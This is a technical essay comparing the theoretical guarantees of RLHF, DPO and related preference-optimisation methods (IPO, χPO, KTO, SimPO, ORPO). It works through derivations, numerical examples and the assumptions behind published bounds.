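# Comparing the theoretical guarantees of RLHF, DPO and other preference-based alignment methods

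## The methods and what a guarantee about them says

Preference-based alignment methods train a language model on many thousands of human comparisons. For each comparison, a person reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. The longest-established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a reward model to these comparisons and then trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), fits the language model directly to the comparisons, without a reward model. Theorists have since proved bounds on how far the model each method produces can fall short of the best available model. These bounds rest on different assumptions and often measure different things, so comparing them requires knowing what each one assumes and measures.

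### From comparisons to a reward

Theoretical analyses treat the language model as a policy π(y|x), which gives a probability distribution over responses y for each prompt x. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually a pretrained model already fine-tuned on good demonstrations. To build the preference data, developers take n prompts, sample two responses to each from π_ref, and ask a labeller to choose between them. The result is a list of triples (x, y_w, y_l) containing the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one.

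Both methods turn these choices into numbers through the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons from the statistics of the 1950s. It supposes that each response has a hidden true reward r⋆(x,y), and that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r⋆(x,y₁) − r⋆(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, a labeller is equally likely to prefer either. If the rewards differ by 1, the labeller prefers the higher-reward response with probability 0.731, and if they differ by 2, with probability 0.881. Because these probabilities depend only on the difference, adding the same number to every reward for a prompt doesn't change them, so comparisons can determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt.

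RLHF works in two stages. In the reward stage it searches a class of reward models for the one that makes the observed choices most likely, which means minimising the average of

−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)).

This is logistic regression on pairs. The reward model is typically the language model itself with a new last layer that outputs a single number. In the policy stage, RLHF takes the fitted reward r̂ and looks for the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective

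E[r̂(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

with the expectation over prompts and over responses from π. The KL divergence is the average, under π, of log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves weight onto responses that π_ref seldom produces. The temperature β sets the price of that movement. Developers pay it because a reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it was fitted on, and because the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Since generating text is not a differentiable operation, they usually do the maximising with a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

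Replacing the fitted reward in the objective with the true reward gives two measures of a policy. The plain value J(π) is the expected true reward of the policy's responses. The regularised value J_β(π) is J(π) minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. RLHF maximises an estimate of J_β, but many theorems about RLHF bound J.

### The closed form, and how DPO follows from it

If π may be any distribution whatever, the policy stage has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and a reward r, and define

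Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) and π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Put this expression for r into the objective, and the π_ref terms drop out to leave

β log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π_r).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same. The maximiser is therefore π_r, the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward divided by the temperature β. It also follows that, under the true reward, a policy's regularised value falls short of the best possible by exactly β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy, averaged over prompts.

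RLHF cannot simply write this solution down, because Z sums over every response the model could give. DPO gets round the obstacle with the rearranged equation. The Bradley-Terry model needs only a difference of two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt, so each reward contains the same term β log Z(x) and subtraction removes it. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of policies. DPO maximises the likelihood of the data under it, which means minimising the average of

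−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

DPO's loss is the loss RLHF uses to train its reward model, with the policy's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), in place of the reward model. Each training step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, weighted by σ(implicit reward of the loser − implicit reward of the winner), so the pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly change it most.

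For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If the reference policy gives each response probability 1/3 and β = 1, then Z = (e² + e + 1)/3 ≈ 3.702, and log Z ≈ 1.309.

| Response | True reward | exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.691 |
| B | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | −0.309 |
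| C | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | −1.309 |

Every implicit reward equals the true reward minus 1.309, so the differences between rewards are preserved but their absolute values are not. The log-ratio of the optimal probabilities of A and B is log(0.665/0.245) = 1, which equals the difference between their true rewards. Labellers prefer A to B at a rate of σ(1) = 0.731.

The expected DPO gradient is also zero at this policy. Labellers pick A over B in 73.1% of comparisons, and each of these pairs pushes the policy towards A with weight σ(−1) = 0.269. They pick B in the other 26.9%, and each of those pairs pushes the policy towards B with weight 0.731, so the two effects cancel.

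The optimum has a plain value of 1.575 and a regularised value of 1.309. A policy that always answers A has the highest possible plain value, 2, but its KL divergence from the reference is log 3 ≈ 1.099, so its regularised value is 0.901. The untrained reference policy has a value of 1 on both measures, so its regularised value is higher.

### The original equivalence claim

Rafailov and colleagues claim that DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF. Their main theorem states that, if β is positive and π_ref gives every response some probability, every reward function equals the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) of exactly one policy π, up to a constant for each prompt. Rewards that differ only by such a constant induce the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. A policy whose implicit reward reproduces the true preference probabilities is therefore the optimal policy for the RLHF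 objective.

This argument makes three assumptions. First, preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model, since otherwise there is no true reward for either method to find. (Rafailov and colleagues extend the derivation to Plackett-Luce, which generalises Bradley-Terry from pairs to full rankings.) Second, the model classes must be unrestricted, because the derivation of the closed form allows any distribution over responses. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the original setting as tabular, which in effect means a free parameter for every prompt and response, and studies how the methods differ when the models cannot represent the solution. It confirms that RLHF and DPO reach the same, highest regularised value when both model classes are adequate, data are unlimited and optimisation is exact. Third, the fit must be correct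 at every response, including those that rarely appear in the data, so this assumption fails when coverage is weak.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove a version of the equivalence that does not need this last condition. They assume that the reward models and the policies' implicit rewards form the same set of functions, that optimisation is exact, and that the best-fitting policy among all policies is in the class being trained. RLHF and DPO then have the same solutions on any finite dataset, whatever its coverage, because maximum likelihood does not depend on how a model is parameterised. The same function fits best whether it is written as a reward or as a log-ratio of policies.

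Swamy and colleagues' theorem shows that the two methods have the same set of solutions. It doesn't guarantee that those solutions are good, and with little data both methods can be wrong in the same way. Where the data leave several rewards tied, one run of each method may still produce different solutions from that set.

### What to record from a theorem

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, state a guarantee that is typical in form. It concerns χPO, a variant of DPO with a stronger penalty for leaving the reference policy. For the trained policy π̂ and a comparator policy π_c, the bound is

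J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≲ V_max · e^(2·R_max) · √( C(π_c) · log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The left side is the suboptimality gap. Here is what stands behind the symbols.

| Item to record | In the χPO theorem |
|---|---|
| Value measured | Plain value J |
| Comparator | Any policy, with the penalty weight tuned to it |
| Data source | A fixed set of n labelled pairs, both responses sampled from π_ref |
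| Coverage condition | C(π_c), the coverage of the comparator alone |
| Model class | A finite class Π that contains the optimum of χPO's own regularised objective, with implicit reward differences of at most V_max |
| Preference model | Bradley-Terry, with true rewards between 0 and R_max |
| Optimisation assumption | Training finds the exact maximiser over Π |
| Rate and constants | 1/√n, times V_max·e^(2·R_max) and an unspecified number that the sign ≲ conceals |

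The value measured comes first because changing it can reverse a ranking. For example, the policy that always answers A has a gap of zero in plain value but 0.408 in regularised value. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) defines both gaps and bounds the plain one, with an extra term for the difference between them. Shi and colleagues use the regularised gap because, they argue, RLHF and DPO are both designed to minimise it.

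χPO's bound grows with the square root of C(π_c) only if the user tunes the penalty weight to a particular comparator, and Huang and colleagues do not know how to choose the ideal weight from data. If the user sets the weight without knowing the ideal value, the guarantee covers every comparator at once, but the bound grows with C(π_c) itself.

Huang and colleagues assume that both responses come from π_ref, but this assumption often fails without being noticed. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiment, for example, the comparisons came from an earlier project, whose labellers had judged the outputs of a different, though similarly trained, model.

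Coverage here means C(π), the average under π of the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). In the three-response example, it is 1 for the reference policy, 1.53 for the regularised optimum and 3 for the policy that always answers A. If the reference policy produced A only once in a thousand samples, the policy that always answers A would have a coverage of 1,000, and a guarantee with that policy as the comparator would require several hundred times as many comparisons.

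The bounds depend on the size of the model class through its logarithm, log|Π|. Bounds for linear models depend on a dimension instead. Nika and colleagues, for example, assume that rewards are linear in d_R known features, that policies are log-linear in d_P features, and that an oracle solves every optimisation problem exactly. Their bounds grow with d_R and d_P. When they replace the oracle with a real procedure, the bounds gain terms that shrink exponentially with the number of training steps.

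Constants deserve more attention than they usually get. The factor e^(2·R_max) comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which labellers nearly always choose a response that is far better than the alternative, and nearly unanimous votes give little information about the size of the difference. Suppose R_max is 2 as in the example, V_max is 4, the class holds a million policies, δ is 0.05, C(π_c) is 1.53, and the hidden number is 1. Rewards lie between 0 and 2, so no gap can exceed 2, but the bound drops below 2 only after about 307,000 comparisons. With fewer comparisons, it is true but uninformative. A constant may also contain something the user controls. Nika and colleagues' bound for DPO has β in a denominator, and it applies only above a minimum sample size that rises as β falls.

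### Probability, upper bounds and lower bounds

The phrase "with probability at least 1 − δ" refers to randomness in the data. If we collected the whole preference dataset many times, with new prompts, samples and labels, and trained on each, the bound would hold in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the repetitions. It doesn't apply to any single response, because the gap is an average over prompts and responses. The bound loosens slowly as δ shrinks, because δ is inside a logarithm. Reducing the risk of failure from 5% to 0.05% raises log(1/δ) from about 3.0 to 7.6.

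An upper bound limits the gap on every problem that meets the assumptions. With a rate of 1/√n, halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. A lower bound for one method shows that its gap is at least a certain size on some problem that meets the same assumptions. A minimax lower bound covers all methods. It shows that for every method, there is some problem on which the gap is at least that large. When a method's upper bound matches the minimax lower bound up to constants, theorists call the common value the minimax rate, and no algorithm can achieve a better rate in the worst case.

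Theorists write Θ when an upper and a lower bound agree up to constants. Nika and colleagues state their results for RLHF and DPO using Θ and call them minimax bounds. In their proof sketch for DPO, the lower bound comes from a constructed example with convenient features, so Θ does not give the size of the gap on every problem. Huang and colleagues say only that they believe their bound for χPO is the best possible in the special case of a bandit problem, where there are no prompts to generalise across.

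### What it takes to show that one method is better

An upper bound equals the true worst-case gap plus any slack in the proof. Suppose one method has a worst-case gap of 0.02 and a proved bound of 0.3, while another has a worst-case gap of 0.1 and a proved bound of 0.2. The second method has the smaller bound but the larger gap. A comparison of upper bounds therefore depends on how tight the proofs are, and the order may change when someone finds a sharper proof. Showing that a method is worse requires a lower bound on its worst-case gap or an explicit problem on which it fails.

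In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compare two policies that act on a reward fitted by maximum likelihood, with rewards linear in d features. The greedy policy always gives the response with the highest estimated reward. The pessimistic policy first marks down responses that are rare in the data. Under a coverage assumption, the pessimistic policy's gap is of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n). On some problems that satisfy the same assumption, the greedy policy's expected gap stays at 0.1 or more for every n above 1, so no better proof can show that it shrinks to zero. This result does not apply to RLHF in the two-stage form described above, because the greedy policy has no KL penalty.

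Shi and colleagues prove that reward learning can be more accurate than DPO with the same amount of data. In their task a response is two tokens (words or pieces of words) long, and its reward is linear in d features, of which only k matter for the first token. A reward model can use this sparsity. A DPO policy's choice of first token depends on what is likely to follow, which mixes the reward with the reference policy and destroys the sparsity. The squared error in reward differences on the training pairs is at most of order k·log(d)/n for a reward model restricted to k active features. For the DPO model, every estimator has an error of at least order d/n once n is at least of order d².

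If d = 1,000, k = 10, n = 1,000,000 and all hidden constants are 1, the reward model's error is at most 0.00007 and DPO's is at least 0.001. But the reward model's bound is for an estimator that has to find the best k features, which is in general a hard search problem. The estimator that Shi and colleagues describe as computationally efficient has a weaker bound of √(k·log(d)/n), or 0.0083 here. Because this is above DPO's lower bound, the proof shows that DPO has a larger error than the first estimator but not whether it does better or worse than the efficient one.

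Shi and colleagues extend the separation from reward error to the suboptimality gap in regularised value, where RLHF's gap is at most of order √(k·d·log(d)/n) and DPO's is at least of order d²/n. With the same numbers, DPO's lower bound begins to apply at about one million comparisons, and RLHF's upper bound stays below it until about 14 million. Beyond that, RLHF's upper bound is the larger of the two, and the theorem no longer ranks the methods.

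## Writing the methods in one notation

DPO has many variants, and most of them change only one part of its derivation. Three general formulations organise these variants. They differ in whether the changed part is the way preference probabilities enter the objective, the loss that training minimises, or the divergence that holds the policy near the reference. With the prompt x left out to keep the formulas short, define the log-ratio margin between two responses as

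ρ(y, y′) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′)).

The margin is zero when the policy gives the two responses the same relative odds as the reference policy does. β times the margin is the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, so DPO's loss is −log σ(βρ(y_w, y_l)).

### Transforming the preference probabilities

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, propose an objective with no reward in it, which they call ΨPO. Let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a labeller prefers y to y′, and let μ be the distribution that the responses in the data come from. For any non-decreasing function Ψ on the interval from 0 to 1, ΨPO maximises

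E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π and y′ from μ.

The KL penalty and μ stay fixed while Ψ varies. Averaging Ψ over y′ gives each response y a number g(y), which serves as its reward. The closed form for KL-regularised problems then gives an optimal margin of (g(y) − g(y′))/β, where β is the temperature that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write as τ.

One choice of Ψ is the log-odds, log(q/(1−q)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of y beating y′ equal r⋆(y) − r⋆(y′). Averaging over y′ gives r⋆(y) minus a constant, so the optimum is the same as for RLHF and DPO.

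Without the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO still share an optimum with each other, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove, provided some reward minimises the logistic loss. It need not be the log-odds optimum. Setting the derivative of the logistic loss to zero shows that the fitted reward satisfies

E[σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y′))] = p(y ≻ μ),

where the expectation is over y′ from μ and p(y ≻ μ) is the average win rate of y against such responses. The left side rises with r̂(y), so the fitted reward ranks responses by average win rate. The log-odds objective ranks them by average log-odds, which one nearly unanimous pairing can dominate.

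Setting Ψ to the identity gives identity preference optimisation (IPO), where g(y) is the average win rate. With exact preference probabilities and unrestricted models, IPO therefore ranks responses by implicit reward in the same order as RLHF and DPO, and only the spacing between the rewards differs.

In one of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' experiments, the fourth of four responses beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third 75% of the time. They report that at β = 0.1 IPO favours the fourth response and DPO the first, and they attribute DPO's result to the 99% pairing. But the average win rates are 0.69 for the fourth and 0.50 for the first, so if pairs are drawn uniformly, the exact DPO optimum also favours the fourth. The reported difference probably comes from the sampling or the training.

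IPO can also learn directly from comparisons. Its optimal margin is (p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ))/β, so the natural loss is the squared distance of ρ from that target. The data don't contain win rates, only single votes. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that putting the vote (1 if y wins, 0 if it loses) in place of the difference in win rates changes the expected loss only by a constant. The proof requires the two responses to be independent draws from μ. Counting every pair in both orders and completing the square then gives the IPO loss, the average of

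(ρ(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β))².

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" also proves that the IPO loss has a unique optimum when μ and π_ref can produce the same set of responses. If μ never produces some response, the loss doesn't constrain that response's probability. Both results assume exact preference probabilities, so neither bounds the error after n comparisons. IPO maximises a win rate minus a KL penalty, which is neither J nor J_β.

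### Pairs on which all the labels agree

When two responses appear equally often in the data and labellers prefer the first with probability p, DPO's optimal margin is log(p/(1−p))/β. IPO's is (p − 1/2)/β, the average of a target of 1/(2β) for the fraction p of labels that favour the first response and a target of −1/(2β) for the rest. If the reference policy gives each response probability 1/2, the optima are as follows.

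| p | β | DPO margin | DPO probability of the first | IPO margin | IPO probability of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 13.9 | over 0.9999 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.39 | 0.800 | 0.3 | 0.574 |
| 1 | 0.1 | infinite | 1 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | 1 | 0.5 | 0.622 |
| 1 | 10 | infinite | 1 | 0.05 | 0.512 |

When p = 1, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so its optimum puts all the probability on the winner whatever the value of β. IPO's margin stops at 5 when β = 0.1, which still gives the winner 99.3% of the probability, so the two policies hardly differ when β is small. Raising β brings the IPO policy back towards the reference but doesn't change the DPO optimum.

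Unanimous labels are common even when people disagree, because most pairs get few labels. If 80% of labellers would prefer one response, three labels all favour it with probability 0.51, and a single label is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained small policies on three responses, with one label for each pair and labels that ranked the responses consistently. DPO converged to always giving the top response at every temperature they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. For the same reason, DPO drives the probability of a response towards zero if it loses every comparison it appears in. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect this to happen more often in real data, where a rarely sampled response may never win.

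In theory RLHF has the same flaw, since it has the same optimum as DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it does better in practice because developers regularise the reward model. This keeps the fitted rewards finite, so the KL penalty still constrains the policy. The explanation is informal and relies on the reward model not fitting the data exactly, whereas the equivalence theorems assume that it does.

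### Changing the loss

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) keeps DPO's margin and changes the loss. Each method in its family minimises the average of f(βρ(y_w, y_l)), where f is a convex function that is decreasing at zero. The candidates for f come from the literature on binary classification, since predicting which response wins is a classification problem. The family includes DPO, IPO and the contrastive part of SLiC, a 2023 method that uses the hinge loss from support vector machines.

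Their equivalence theorem holds for every f in the family. The policy that globally minimises the loss is the KL-regularised optimum for the reward that globally minimises the same f on reward differences. As in Swamy and colleagues' theorem, this follows from rewriting a reward as a log-ratio of policies. Different losses can still lead to different policies, because each may fit a different reward. The difference is easy to calculate for two responses.

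| Loss | f(z) | Method | Optimal βρ for p above 1/2 | At p = 0.8 | At p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | DPO | log(p/(1−p)) | 1.39 | infinite |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | none named | log(p/(1−p)) | 1.39 | infinite |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | none named | half of log(p/(1−p)) | 0.69 | infinite |
| Squared | (z − 1)² | IPO | 2p − 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1−z)² | none named | 2p − 1 | 0.6 | 1 or more |
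| Hinge | max(0, 1−z) | SLiC | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the exponential loss has the same target as DPO at twice the temperature. With the hinge loss, the margin doesn't depend on the strength of the preference, so it is the same for a 51% majority as for a 99% majority. The Savage loss levels off in both directions, so it isn't convex, although Tang and colleagues list it with the convex losses. *DPO Unchained* (2025) argues that convexity is unnecessary and constructs a suitable loss from any strictly increasing link and any strictly increasing model of choice.

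The table also shows that two papers define β differently in the IPO loss. Tang and colleagues write the loss as (βρ − 1)², which gives a target margin of 1/β, while Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use a target of 1/(2β). Setting β to 0.1 therefore gives a target of 10 in the first paper and 5 in the second.

Even in a shared notation, the same β regularises different losses by different amounts. Tang and colleagues expand the loss around the reference policy and find that, to second order, every smooth member of the family behaves like the squared loss with temperature |f″(0)/f′(0)|·β. For the logistic loss that ratio is 1/2, so DPO needs about twice the β of the squared loss to stay equally close to the reference. In a summarisation experiment that used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the ground truth, the squared and truncated quadratic losses did best with β near 1 and most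 of the others with β near 10, but their best performance was similar. A difference between DPO and IPO at the same β could therefore be mostly due to the choice of β.

The expansion also shows that the penalty in these losses is the average of ρ² over pairs in the dataset, not the KL divergence. The gradient of the KL divergence also equals that of a squared log-ratio, but averaged over responses from the current policy. Both penalties are zero at the reference policy. In Tang and colleagues' language model experiments, they moved together near the reference policy but less closely as the policy moved away. Tang and colleagues also construct a case in which the dataset penalty has local minima far from the reference, so training can reduce that penalty without reducing the KL divergence. This is consistent with the equivalence theorem, which concerns only global minimisers.

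### Changing the divergence

The log-ratio in all these formulas comes from the KL divergence. KL is one of the f-divergences, which average f(π/π_ref) under the reference policy for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. This f defines the distance from the reference and is unrelated to the f in the loss. Choosing f(z) = z·log z gives KL.

At an optimum that gives every response some probability, moving a little probability between responses cannot help, so r(y) − β·f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) has the same value for all of them. Rearranging gives

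r(y) = β·f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels when two responses are compared, and the rest of DPO's derivation works with f′ in place of the logarithm. According to Huang and colleagues, Wang and colleagues proved in 2023 that this link holds when f is differentiable and f′ is undefined at zero. The second condition stops the optimum from dropping any response entirely. The chi-squared divergence fails that condition, so χPO adds a KL term to it.

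These variants keep the Bradley-Terry model and the likelihood but change the target. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the optimal probabilities under the usual KL penalty were 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Reversing the KL divergence (f(z) = −log z) changes them to 0.647, 0.220 and 0.133. Each policy reproduces the labellers' preferences exactly through its own link, so even unlimited preference data can't determine which one to use. The choice depends on which kind of departure from the reference the developer wants to penalise.

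### Where KTO, SimPO and ORPO differ

Three widely used methods do not fit any of these formulations. The preference learning survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the formulas for all three.

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, the subject of *KTO* (2024), learns from single responses labelled good or bad. Its loss function draws on prospect theory, a psychological account in which people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and treats the two labels asymmetrically. The method has no second response whose β log Z(x) term would cancel the first by subtraction, so the loss function needs some other point of comparison.

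SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, keeps pairs and the logistic loss but replaces the implicit reward. Its reward is (β/|y|)·log π(y), where |y| is the length of the response, and a fixed margin γ is subtracted from the difference between winner and loser. Solving for the policy gives

π(y) = exp(|y|·(r(y) + c)/β),

with c chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The reference policy has disappeared and the length has moved into the exponent. The margin also distorts the fitted reward. For a pair that labellers decide one way 80% of the time, the loss with γ = 1 is lowest at a reward difference of 2.15, while the Bradley-Terry value is 1.39.

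ORPO, which Hong, Lee and Thorne proposed in the same year, also drops the reference policy. Its loss combines an ordinary supervised loss on the winning response with a term that compares the odds, π/(1−π), of the two responses. The supervised term rewards imitating the winner however weak the preference was, so the minimiser is a compromise between imitating the winner and raising its odds relative to the loser's.

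Tang and colleagues' equivalence theorem doesn't cover these three methods, because none of their losses depends on βρ alone. Raheja and Pochhi don't bound the suboptimality gap for any of them, in either plain or regularised value. A bound in J_β would also be an odd way to judge SimPO or ORPO, since neither includes the KL penalty that J_β subtracts.

### The survey's three axes

Raheja and Pochhi propose comparing methods along three axes: the preference model, the form of regularisation, and the source and coverage of the data. A single choice can move a method along two of these axes, although they describe them as orthogonal. For example, replacing the log-odds with the identity in ΨPO removes the Bradley-Terry assumption and also makes the KL penalty effective again on unanimous pairs. The axes also omit the value measured, the comparator and the model class, so they are more useful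 for classifying methods than for comparing theorems.

In their survey, Raheja and Pochhi call their central definition ΨPO and credit it to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, but it uses a convex function of the log-ratio margin, which is Tang and colleagues' family. In the original ΨPO, Ψ acts on a preference probability inside an objective to be maximised. The two definitions are not interchangeable. With the identity function, the survey's definition makes the average margin the loss, and minimising that would push the winner's probability down without limit. Raheja and Pochhi also claim that KTO, SimPO and ORPO are special cases, but their theorem on special cases covers only DPO, IPO and SLiC.

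The survey's restatement of a result on coverage omits some of its conditions. According to the survey, offline methods such as DPO need data that cover every policy, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage of only the optimal one. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), the source of the result, assumes bounded rewards and Bradley-Terry preferences, and for RLHF it requires coverage of every policy within a given KL distance of the reference. This can be far more demanding than covering only the optimal policy. If the reference produces a response once in a million samples, a policy that produces it 2% of the time can have a KL divergence of only about 0.18 from the reference but a probability ratio of 20,000 for that response.

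The survey's proof sketch attributes the advantage to online methods exploring high-reward responses that are missing from the data. In Song and colleagues' setting, though, RLHF generates new responses but gets no new labels, and its reward model is still trained on the fixed dataset. Another of the survey's theorems describes how true reward falls as training over-optimises a learned reward. It restates a curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted to experimental results in 2023.

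### The same target with different errors

Writing two methods in the same form shows which policy each approaches with unlimited data, an unrestricted model and exact optimisation, but not how fast. The logistic and Savage losses lead to the same policy whenever the Bradley-Terry model holds, so their results differ only with finite data.

Suppose the model has one unknown number θ, whose true value is 1. The rewards differ by θ in half of the comparisons and by 3θ in the other half. Both losses recover θ exactly as the number of comparisons goes to infinity. By the standard large-sample formulas, the estimate from n comparisons has a variance of about 3.32/n with the logistic loss and 5.18/n with the Savage loss. The Savage loss therefore needs about 56% more comparisons for the same accuracy.

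Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, treat DPO as a problem of predicting labels and separate three sources of error. The first is finite data. The second is a model class that is too small, which a larger network can fix. The third arises when no reward fits the preferences, whatever the size of the network. For any responses A, B and C, the reward differences A − B, B − C and C − A sum to zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model these differences equal the log-odds of the preferences, so the log-odds must also sum to zero. If labellers prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 80% of the time, their order is consistent, but the log-odds sum to 1.39 + 1.39 − 1.39 = 1.39, so no reward can reproduce these preferences.

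Wills and colleagues bound DPO's excess logistic loss, which is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss any predictor could reach. From this they derive a bound on accuracy, meaning how often the policy raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other's, compared with the reference policy. The shortfall in accuracy is at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.01 allows a shortfall of up to about 0.14. A policy can have perfect accuracy while making both responses less likely, so a guarantee on accuracy doesn't by itself limit the suboptimality gap in J or J_β.

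## Measuring both guarantees against the same value

Theorems that bound a suboptimality gap define that gap in different ways. Nika et al. and Huang et al. bound the gap in plain value, or plain gap. Song et al. and Shi et al. bound the regularised gap, J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂), where π*_β is the policy with the highest regularised value. Ranking methods by these bounds requires first converting them to the same value.

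### From the regularised gap to the plain gap

By definition, J(π) = J_β(π) + β·KL(π ‖ π_ref). Writing this equation for a comparator π and for the trained policy π̂, and subtracting, gives

J(π) − J(π̂) = J_β(π) − J_β(π̂) + β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β·KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref).

No policy has a higher regularised value than π*_β, so replacing J_β(π) with J_β(π*_β) can only raise the right side. Dropping the last term can only raise it too, because a KL divergence is never negative. Therefore

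J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ [J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂)] + β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This holds for every comparator and every training method. Nika and colleagues prove the case where the comparator is the best policy, and they keep the term dropped here.

The conversion can be loose. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, suppose training finds π*_β exactly, so the regularised gap is zero, and take the policy that always answers A as the comparator. At β = 1, the conversion gives an upper bound of 1.099 on the plain gap, while the actual gap is 2 − 1.575 = 0.425. At β = 0.1, the bound is 0.110, but the actual gap is only 0.000045 because π*_β almost always answers A.

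In the other direction, the same algebra gives

J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂) = J(π*_β) − J(π̂) + β·[KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref) − KL(π*_β ‖ π_ref)].

The penalty that matters is now the trained policy's, and a small plain gap doesn't limit it. If the reference policy produced A once in a thousand samples, a policy that always answers A would still have a plain gap of zero, but its KL divergence from the reference would be 6.9. RLHF automatically limits the penalty to at most the range of the fitted reward, because the trained policy scores at least as well as the reference on the objective it maximises. This limit is useless because that range is usually as large as the largest possible plain gap. Turning a plain guarantee into a regularised one therefore requires a separate bound on how far training moves the policy.

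### Nika and colleagues' bounds for RLHF and DPO

Nika and colleagues assume a fixed dataset, Bradley-Terry preferences and true rewards between 0 and 1. As before, d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy features. K is the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference. Nika and colleagues' upper bounds on the plain gap, omitting constants and logarithms, are as follows.

| Setting | RLHF | DPO |
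|---|---|---|
| Linear true reward, exact optimisation | βK + √(d_R/n) | βK + d_P/(βn) |
| After t training steps, add | (1 − 1/n)^t + e^(−t)/β | (1/β)·(1 − β/n)^t |
| If the true reward is not linear, add | ε | βK′ |

The βK term comes from the conversion, and the other terms bound the regularised gap. DPO is a logistic regression whose coefficients are β times the policy's parameters. The squared error of the coefficients is of order d_P/n, so the squared error of the parameters is of order d_P/(β²n). The regularised gap is at most of order β times the parameters' squared error, which gives d_P/(βn).

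Suppose d_R = 100, d_P = 1,000 and n = 100,000. The RLHF term is √0.001 ≈ 0.032 at any temperature β. The DPO term is 0.1 at β = 0.1 and 1 at β = 0.01. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no gap can exceed 1, and the DPO term at β = 0.01 is therefore uninformative.

These figures ignore all constants, which are large. The full RLHF theorem multiplies the square root by 2 + e^(2F) + e^(−2F), where F limits the size of the reward parameters. For F = 1 this is 9.5. The theorem also multiplies by a coverage factor, the inverse square root of the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix (with the theorem's smoothing parameter near zero). Because the features have length at most 1, the matrix's 100 eigenvalues sum to at most 4, so the smallest is at most 0.04 and the factor is at least 5. The RLHF term becomes at least 1.5, which is also uninformative. DPO's proof contains the square of a similar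 factor, and that square is at least 250 with 1,000 features. The worked figures show how the terms scale but are poor estimates of a real model's gap.

Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF can remove the βK term by setting β to zero, while DPO can't, because the other term in DPO's bound would grow without limit. They recommend β = √(d_P/n) for DPO, which is 0.1 here and gives a total of 0.1 + 0.1·K. But at β = 0, RLHF becomes the greedy policy, and Zhu and colleagues showed that this policy's gap does not always shrink with more data. The two results are compatible because the coverage factor in Nika and colleagues' bound becomes very large when the data miss a direction in feature space.

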